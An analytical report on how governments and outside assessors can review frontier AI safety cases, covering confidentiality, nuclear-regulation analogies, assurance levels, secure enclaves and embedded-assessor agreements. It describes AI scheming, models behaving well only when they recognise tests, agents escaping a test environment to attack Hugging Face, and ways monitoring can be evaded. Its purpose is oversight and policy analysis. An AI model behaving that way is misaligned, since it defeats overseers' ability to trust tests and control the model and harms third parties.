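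Confidentiality also gives little protection against enforcement. The AI Office can keep a Model Report secret and still use it to prove that the developer broke the law. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases after an incident to judge whether a developer was negligent. A victim who sues may not need the government's copy, since a court can order the developer to produce its own.

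### What each side fears

Suppose an employee of the developer in the API example writes a memo saying that the biological red line is too high. The memo would help a reviewer, but if someone later used the model in an attack, it would also show that the company had been warned. A company that expects its documents to be used as evidence in court has a reason to ask staff to write less, or to let lawyers soften what they wrote.

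The Frontier Model Forum is an AI industry trade body. Its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members and warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. Kolt and colleagues add that a developer may hold back unless it knows its rivals are taking the same risk.

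Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations or repairing safeguards. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief describes none of them. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Companies can't fine one another, so their experience is weak evidence of how frank they would be with a regulator.

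The public fears the opposite, that secrecy will hide a weak review or a favour to the industry. This can happen even when a regulator has full legal access, as it did in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about its flight-control software and that the regulator's oversight had been grossly insufficient.

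### Limits on use and a separate recipient

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that sharing information should not by itself trigger a duty to report. This is reasonable for near misses and early warning signs, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves. But if the rule were applied too broadly, a developer whose model weights were stolen could mention the theft in a voluntary forum and then claim that it need not report it. The duty to report should depend on what happened, regardless of where the company disclosed it.

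A 2002 American law offers a model for a narrower protection. A company can volunteer information about critical infrastructure to the Department of Homeland Security, which then cannot release it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the company acted in good faith, nobody may use the submission directly against it in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The government can still bring a case with evidence it obtained independently. CAISI belongs to a different department, so developers that send it evidence do not get this protection.

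Governments can also have the information sent to a body that cannot punish anyone. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their mistakes in confidence to NASA. The aviation regulator has promised not to use those reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The Commons committee's proposal for an AI regulator separate from AISI could separate the two roles in a similar way. Developers might tell AISI more if they knew it would not pass every admission to the regulator.

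Unlike a pilot filing a report, however, a developer submitting a safety case is asking for a decision based on it. A regulator that cannot act on the case cannot refuse approval when the argument fails. Protection therefore suits incident reports and frank internal comments better than the central claims of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe a temporary compromise in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot penalise them or restrict a release. The regulator would learn how to review cases and gain stronger powers later if the evidence showed that future models were seriously dangerous. In the meantime, an unsafe model could go on sale.

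### Published reasons and audits of the regulator

A regulator can explain most decisions without revealing secrets. It could publish which claims it challenged, what the developer changed in response, and which validity conditions apply. In the API example, it could say that it rejected the first elicitation record as too weak without publishing any of the biology questions. Publishing these explanations would make a careless review easier to spot, unless the regulator used the same bland wording every time.

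Auditors can go further, because they can read the secret material. The US Government Accountability Office examines federal agencies on behalf of Congress, and in 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent foreign experts to review Britain's nuclear regulators. Such audits usually come too late to affect a particular decision, and they focus more on how the regulator works than on whether its decisions were right. Buhl and colleagues also mention an appeals process. A developer would use it to contest a refusal, but members of the public could hardly contest an approval without seeing the safety case. An independent reviewer with the right to appeal on their behalf would partly correct this imbalance.

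### How Britain assesses a reactor design

Britain has used most of these measures together since 2007 in its Generic Design Assessment of nuclear reactors. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a design before anyone builds it in Britain. The company behind the design enters the process voluntarily and pays for the regulators' time. In the current version, the company and the regulators agree the scope, then the regulators assess the fundamentals of the design, followed by the detail.

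The company submits a safety report and many supporting technical documents. The regulators can see all of this, including trade secrets and security arrangements, but inspectors read only a sample closely and spend most time on the parts that are new or carry the greatest risk. They send queries for information, raise "observations" when they see a possible shortfall, and raise "issues" when a shortfall is serious enough to prevent acceptance. The observations and issues are published online, together with the company's plans for resolving them.

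The company also publishes its case on a website, after removing commercial secrets and details that would help an attacker. Anyone can comment there, the company replies, and the regulators read both the comments and the replies. The Environment Agency holds its own public consultation on its provisional findings. At the end, the regulators publish their assessments by technical subject. Even after a design is accepted, the operator needs a site licence and further consents before building.

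The assessment of the EPR, a French reactor design, shows how this works when a design has a problem. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly announced that the reactor's everyday control systems and its safety systems were too closely connected, so one fault might disable both. The designers made changes, including, in Britain, a simpler backup that did not depend on computers. ONR accepted the design in December 2012, about five years after the assessment began. The regulators had compared their findings and told the public what the problem was without releasing the drawings, and each government still made its own decision.

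### Where the comparison fails

A reactor design changes little once a regulator has accepted it, but a developer may retrain an AI model or change its tools within weeks. Five years is longer than most frontier models stay in use. An AI regulator would have to begin its review during training and approve a range of later changes in advance, much as the safety margin in the API example allows for later changes.

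Nuclear inspectors also have better evidence. They know the physics of a reactor and have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. ONR also publishes numerical targets. The total frequency of accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people should be below 10^-5 a year, and ONR does not normally ask for further safety improvements if it is below 10^-7. The API example's limit is of the same order as the stricter figure, but nobody has comparable data for calculating an AI model's risk.

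Nuclear regulators also have more power over companies. A company that wants to sell a reactor in Britain has a strong reason to answer every question, while most AI developers can release a model without approval. Publishing an AI safety case also carries other risks because of the hazardous test material in it. The nuclear practice that transfers best is the public list of objections, which an AI regulator could maintain even if it reviewed cases much faster and published less of each one.

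### Whether governments can read the cases

Kolt and colleagues list four things that a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. They describe this combination as a new capability for governments to develop. Few bodies have all four. AISI, for example, has the technical competence but not the legal authority.

Receiving a safety case does a government little good if nobody reads it properly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, which Buhl and colleagues cite, found that the manufacturer's safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence team still signed it off, amid a widespread assumption that an aircraft with such a long record must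 be safe. A careful reader with no special knowledge of aircraft could have noticed the unfinished entries.

Reviewing safety cases for frontier AI could take about 45 full-time specialists, by a rough estimate. This assumes that six developers each release three major models a year and that a thorough review takes ten specialists three months. It excludes work on updates and incidents. At $250,000 a person, the $10 million that CAISI receives each year would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. AISI has a larger staff, but they also design tests, attack safeguards and do research. These bodies could probably review a few cases well, but not every major release. ONR, by comparison, has several hundred staff and recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates.

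European law requires member states to give their national authorities adequate money, staff and cybersecurity, as the law firm CMS notes. But Model Reports go to the AI Office, which depends on the Commission's budget. Gauci proposes an industry levy to pay for secure review facilities, and would extend the work of the AI Act's scientific panel. A levy makes sense because the cost of review rises with the number of models, but the government should set it in advance so that a developer cannot reward a lenient reviewer.

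Even with funding, governments will not fill the posts quickly. Buhl and colleagues expect that governments may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract people from AI companies, where most of the expertise is. They suggest starting with a provisional advisory body and giving it the power to make decisions as it gains experience. A regulator could also commission outsiders to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and read it alongside the developer's argument that it is safe.

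## What an assessor needs to see, and how it can be shown securely

Assessors can supply some of the expertise that governments lack, but they usually cannot demand evidence and see only what a developer shows them. How much of a safety case they can check depends on which systems, records and people they have access to.

### Kinds of access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessor has to look at a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together, because a sound model can still cause harm in a badly run company. The table below pairs eight kinds of access with claims that might appear in a safety case like the API example. Without the access in the first column, an assessor has to take the claim in the third column largely on trust.

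| Access | What it includes | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Risk analysis, test plans, scoring rules | The list of dangers is complete enough, and the tests measure the skills that matter. |
| The model through an interface | Answers to the assessor's own prompts | The safeguards stop attackers in the version that customers use. |
| The model with safeguards removed | Answers to questions it would normally refuse | The model scores below the red line because it lacks the skill, not because it refuses. |
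| Internals | The weights, and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it works | The model is not concealing a skill during tests. |
| Training records | Data, rewards, and checkpoints, the versions saved during training | Training did not reward the model for deceiving people. |
| Logs | What the model did in real use and what the monitors flagged | The monitoring assistant catches misuse outside a test. |
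| Staff interviews | Employees' own accounts of their work | Testers followed the written procedure even when a release was near. |
| Governance records | Release checklists, internal warnings, decisions | The people who approved the release knew about the failed tests. |

Black-box access lets evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internals and modify it, for example by training it further. Grey-box access lies in between.

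An assessor often needs several kinds of access to check one test result. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of the large developers, notes that repeating a company's test may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Even the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, can change the result. An assessor who reads the test design without running the test may notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but will miss a bug in the scoring software.

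An assessor needs to know how the model is deployed as well as which version it is. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer can change the risk by connecting a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. Test results may then be correct but describe a system that no customer ever used.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can judge how much confidence an assessor's report deserves. Two assessors might both report that they found no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks with an API and the other spent three years inside the company.

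**AAL-1, limited assurance,** is a study of one system, usually over a few weeks. The assessor queries several versions of the model through an API, reads the model's reasoning and can switch the safety classifiers on and off. The developer adds an overview of its safeguards and written statements about training, which the assessor takes largely at face value. The assessor might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably miss a skill that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. Assessors at this level typically don't see the developer's safety case, so an AAL-1 report can support or undermine some of its claims but cannot endorse the whole argument.

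**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months. The assessor gets grey-box access, samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. It reads the unredacted safety case and checks most or all of it. It repeats some of the company's tests and compares statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that customers are using the model under review. The assessor still has to trust that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. It can conclude that the company's test results are reproducible and that staff followed the release procedure. It should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not a secret training run.

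An **AAL-3 (high assurance)** assessment lasts for years and gives the assessors white-box access to every model and authority to examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and they directly verify every important part of the safety case. They trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one of the assessors is honest and competent. They could then say that the company had done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

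**AAL-4, very high assurance,** should hold up even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, examine tamper-evident logs and take apart samples of the hardware. They rely on little beyond well-studied cryptography and the assumption that nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade detection. They could conclude that a company had kept to an agreed limit. Brundage and colleagues think verification of an agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

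In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if developers invested in protecting their intellectual property and standardising methods. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and they guessed that these would be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if large investments started soon. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Many of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the work but would also benefit from more of it.

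### What has changed since January 2026

Ordinary practice changed slowly at first. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) still described developers giving access voluntarily and assessors having little time to test. That month, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and pressure for deeper access grew.

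OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research will place six assessors inside the company for a four-month pilot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, lists the materials they can examine: code, datasets, intermediate checkpoints, and reinforcement learning records, including rewards and available reasoning. The pilot is as long as an AAL-2 assessment, and its training records are more detailed than the samples AAL-2 requires. But it covers only agreed claims about selected models, while AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices. AAL-3 would let assessors examine anything they found worrying, which this agreement does not allow.

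Anthropic has promised its embedded assessors access comparable to an employee's. This may fall short of AAL-3, since an ordinary employee cannot open every file or question every colleague.

### The argument for embedded assessment

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of the final version shortly before release. By then a model may have been in use inside the company for a long time, with opportunities to run without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. Apollo Research concludes that assessors have to work inside the company, with the same access as employees, while it develops the model.

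A second post, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), applies this to safety cases. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and sets out what a developer has to be able to claim to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
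3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. People would notice if the model reasoned about it.

An assessor with only the final version can test the second claim and part of the fourth. Testing the first requires training records, and testing the third requires logs of internal use, so an assessor who arrives just before release cannot check most of a safety case that depends on all four claims.

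The premise about internal use is the best supported. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. An assessor who received only final versions before release would not have received that model.

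However, Apollo Research overstates its case in claiming that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and an outside tester might have seen it try to break out of a test environment. But the tester could not have found the flaw in OpenAI's own environment that let the agents escape.

Giving an assessor access would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face either. In an earlier episode, according to Axios, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack. An embedded assessor could have seen the same signs, but would still have had to persuade someone to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding may achieve little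 if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

There is also good evidence that models recognise tests. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research have shown that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use very reliably, and that some models reason about how to respond. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, an assessor would see an average of 0.5 incidents and have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none (0.9995^1000). The logs of 1,000 real tasks would contain about ten incidents. This favours giving assessors the logs, provided that monitoring can pick out those ten.

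Embedding an assessor in the company helps less with testing, because a model can recognise an embedded assessor's test as easily as anyone else's. Access to the model's internals may help, since the assessor can look for signs that the model has noticed the test. But an embedded assessor still has to judge from tests how the model will behave in other settings, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of the assessor Redwood Research as saying it is "very difficult" to learn much about that from a test.

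Finally, the conclusion assumes that only continuous presence is enough. UK AISI describes testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when the developer connects it to a new tool, or when outside research makes it more capable. Such testing would find many dangerous skills earlier at lower cost, but it would not show whether training rewarded deception or how the model behaved between tests. The case for embedding is therefore stronger for claims about scheming than for claims about skills. Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome, because it had taken steps to become an embedded assessor before it published the argument.

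### The costs of wider access

The risk developers mention most is leaks. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that AI companies worry about assessors' staff taking proprietary information to rivals. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, and that an assessor who works for several companies might carry information from one to another. Giving access can also be illegal, since export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain material and privacy law restricts some datasets.

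Apollo Research answers that an assessor can examine sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. This keeps the secrets from the public, but the assessor's own staff still see them. Apollo Research also argues that assessors who serve several developers could build expertise on scheming that no single developer has much commercial reason to develop. However, serving several developers creates the risk that information will pass between rivals, which worries the companies.

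Wider access takes up the time of the people who know the systems best. They have to find records, explain code and escort visitors, possibly while they are also preparing a release. Apollo Research accepts that developers have far more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than outsiders can acquire, so an assessor will keep needing their help. The Frontier Model Forum says fully repeating a company's tests requires a great deal of time and computing power, and may be impossible without revealing secret techniques.

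Fear of leaks can also make employees reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this. Either way, an employee who has heard the story may say less in an interview.

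Testing outside the company has its own dangers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which a model reached real systems from a third party's test environment. In one, the model published a malicious software package that outsiders downloaded and ran. Running the tests at the developer would not by itself prevent this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own environment.

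### Reading rooms, company laptops and divided teams

A reading room lets assessors study documents on the developer's premises without taking copies. Companies negotiating a merger use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets. However, an assessor who understands a training method will still remember it when visiting a competitor. The room also gives the developer a record of what the assessor asked for, which may reveal where the assessor suspects a problem.

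A developer's laptop can block copying and record every file the assessor opens, but it cannot stop someone from photographing the screen. The developer could also see any private test questions and draft findings the assessor puts on it. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent a company from observing or influencing the tests, so an assessor should keep its test material off such a laptop.

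OpenAI combined these methods in a pilot with METR and Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each assessor sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and worked on devices that never left the premises. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in those three weeks, so they were able to do useful work under the restrictions. The pilot provides much less evidence about how well the restrictions protected OpenAI's secrets.

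An assessor can also divide sensitive information among its own staff. A small "clean team" sees the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement and stays out of any work where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Dividing the information limits what one careless or dishonest person can reveal, but it can also hide a flaw that only appears when someone sees two pieces of evidence together. In the API example, if one specialist read only the biology questions and another studied only the classifiers, neither would notice that the classifiers miss exactly the questions the model answers best. At least one person therefore has to see both, and that person could reveal most of the sensitive information.

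### Summaries written by an AI system

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. For example, a system running at the developer could process a million log entries and report how many show an attempt to switch off monitoring, without showing the assessor customers' conversations or the company's code.

With a summarising system, the assessor has to trust the system instead of the developer's staff, and it may overlook or misread something important. A developer that supplies the system can also decide what counts as relevant. The model under review would be the worst choice, because if it were covertly working against its developers, it could leave out the evidence. Summaries may also reveal a secret if the assessor can ask enough well-chosen questions.

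The assessor can check the summaries against a random sample of the originals. If the system left out something important in 5 per cent of documents, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of containing at least one such document. But if a single document among 10,000 contained the decisive evidence, the same sample would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. Sampling can therefore show that a summariser is generally reliable, which is not enough to support a claim that something never happened.

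### Secure enclaves

Assessors also have secrets, mainly test questions that later models must not be trained on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that outside assessment has to protect both sides' secrets. For tests of a model, a secure enclave can do this. It is a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it.

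Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an assessor can share one:

1. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts.
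3. The developer uploads the model, and the assessor uploads the questions and scoring code. Either may hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

The method has moved from a toy example to a commercial model. A 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. For the 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, tested it with unused questions from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model separately with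 private questions about harmful content.

The protection was weaker than the full design would provide. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and the team could not inspect all of it or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to check its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the report of what was running. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and chip maker don't collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so AVERI had to trust the company it wanted to keep its questions from.

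The paper gives no test scores. Its figure of less than 5 per cent extra computing comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia, not from measurements in the pilot. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does. The pilot used a single graphics processor, and the largest models would need many machines linked by encrypted connections. The pilot shows that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into an enclave, but it does not show that the secrets were safe.

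Even a perfect enclave would cover only part of a safety case. It can run a set of questions on a model while keeping both secret, but it doesn't help an assessor find out whether staff ignored a warning or whether the red line is in the right place.

### Cryptographic proofs and missing evidence

A developer can keep a training log private and still make any later change to it detectable by giving the assessor a digital fingerprint of the log. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would extend this to a "proof of training", a cryptographic record of how a model was made. Such methods show that a record is unaltered or that a particular computation took place, but not that the record was accurate when it was written. A secret training run would also leave no record to check.

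Brundage and colleagues recommend looking for such gaps through compute accounting, which compares a company's total computing power with the work it has declared. If a developer's chips could have performed 100 units of work and its records account for only 80, the assessor can ask about the other 20. The method is still technically difficult, and a small undeclared project could fall within the margin of error.

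Assessors can also discover omissions by randomly checking the underlying records and by hearing from employees who can report them without fear. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want assessors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This is consistent with the developer having the burden of proof.

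## The terms on which developers admit assessors

An assessor works inside a developer under a contract that sets what the assessor's staff may examine, whom they may question and what they may publish. Earlier contracts mostly covered tests of particular models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of the company's models, a practice that began with GPT-4. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors examine far more, but on different terms.

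### The pledges of September 2026

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

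Under principles OpenAI added that month, a developer and its assessor should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should control their findings, but the developer may protect sensitive information. The last two principles conflict when the sensitive information is the evidence for a finding. If an assessor discovers how to get past a monitoring system, for example, publishing the proof would help attackers.

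In late September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. A company could therefore comply by inviting an auditor for a week to read documents the company had picked, which is much less than Altman pledged.

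Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters report on CNA. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

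Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

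METR is so far the only assessor in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Assessors in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

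Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control therefore does not yet cover SecureBio. A developer with a right of approval can mislead the public without changing a word. Suppose a company commissions six narrow reviews, two of them find serious faults, and it approves only the other four. Readers would see only four favourable reviews. Announcing each review in advance reduces this danger, because people can ask what happened to one that never appears. Anthropic announced SecureBio's current review in advance.

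The exclusions in METR's agreement could also matter to a safety case. One would let Anthropic withhold an incident investigation that its lawyers had run. Another covers model architecture, which can affect whether monitoring works. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning that the models write out as text, and a design that moved more of that reasoning into numbers that people can't interpret would weaken this safeguard. METR might notice that the text had become less informative but be unable to find out why.

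Six people can cover only part of a large company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He based this on security audits of other organisations, so it is an informed guess. But METR's silence about a part of Anthropic is reassuring only if METR says it looked there.

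### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what each assessment needs, it offered the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

**Apollo Research** will test the four claims about scheming that it set out earlier. It will publish one report on incentives in training and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect scheming. Its pilot will take six people four months, or 24 person-months. The rough estimate above allowed 30 for a thorough review of a whole safety case, so 24 seems reasonable for four claims.

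OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, as UA.News reported.

Apollo also accepted an unusual limit on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. In an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about its own conduct.

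METR is due to carry out two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, monitoring records and records of the model's work on tasks, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The second assessment will examine the monitoring system again after the summer pilot, but METR and OpenAI have agreed to it only preliminarily.

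**Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a weak substitute for an assessment from which outsiders can learn whether OpenAI's claims are true.

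Critics soon compared the terms with Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

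OpenAI's terms fall short of employee-like access, since employees can normally talk to colleagues without the company vetting each one. How much this matters depends on the claim being assessed. To find out whether training rewarded deception, Apollo mostly needs the rewards and the records of what the model did. Reading what staff wrote to one another when something odd happened would help in finding out whether a model misbehaved during internal use.

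### The two developers compared

Of OpenAI's four agreements, Apollo's has the most detailed public terms, so the table compares it with Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about scheming, for agreed models and periods |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
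| Access to systems | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Relevant code, data, training records and checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees |
| Control of conclusions | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo Research, with limits on the evidence it can publish |
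| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories. METR may dispute a redaction publicly. | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may explain the effect. |
| Publication | METR's own assessments | Two reports. Employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof. |

Neither company can suppress a conclusion just because it is unwelcome. OpenAI has more power over the evidence, because nearly everything an assessor sees inside a developer is confidential in some sense. So Apollo could publish an alarming conclusion with little published evidence to support it, and readers would have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

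### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have taken part in a lighter form of assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what private information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a new model is coming out.

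xAI has given METR access and tokens, which are units of use of its models. It is not among the partners that METR names for its pilot risk assessments in METR's *Featured Research*. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, so they have promised independent evaluation. But the Accord does not commit them to letting assessors work inside the company or publish without approval.

### The negotiations over publication

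Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking it on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. To keep secrets from reaching rivals, the companies discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

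Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

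Reuters relied on anonymous sources for the negotiations, but written terms make the sources' account plausible. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish only a broad summary. Reuters reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

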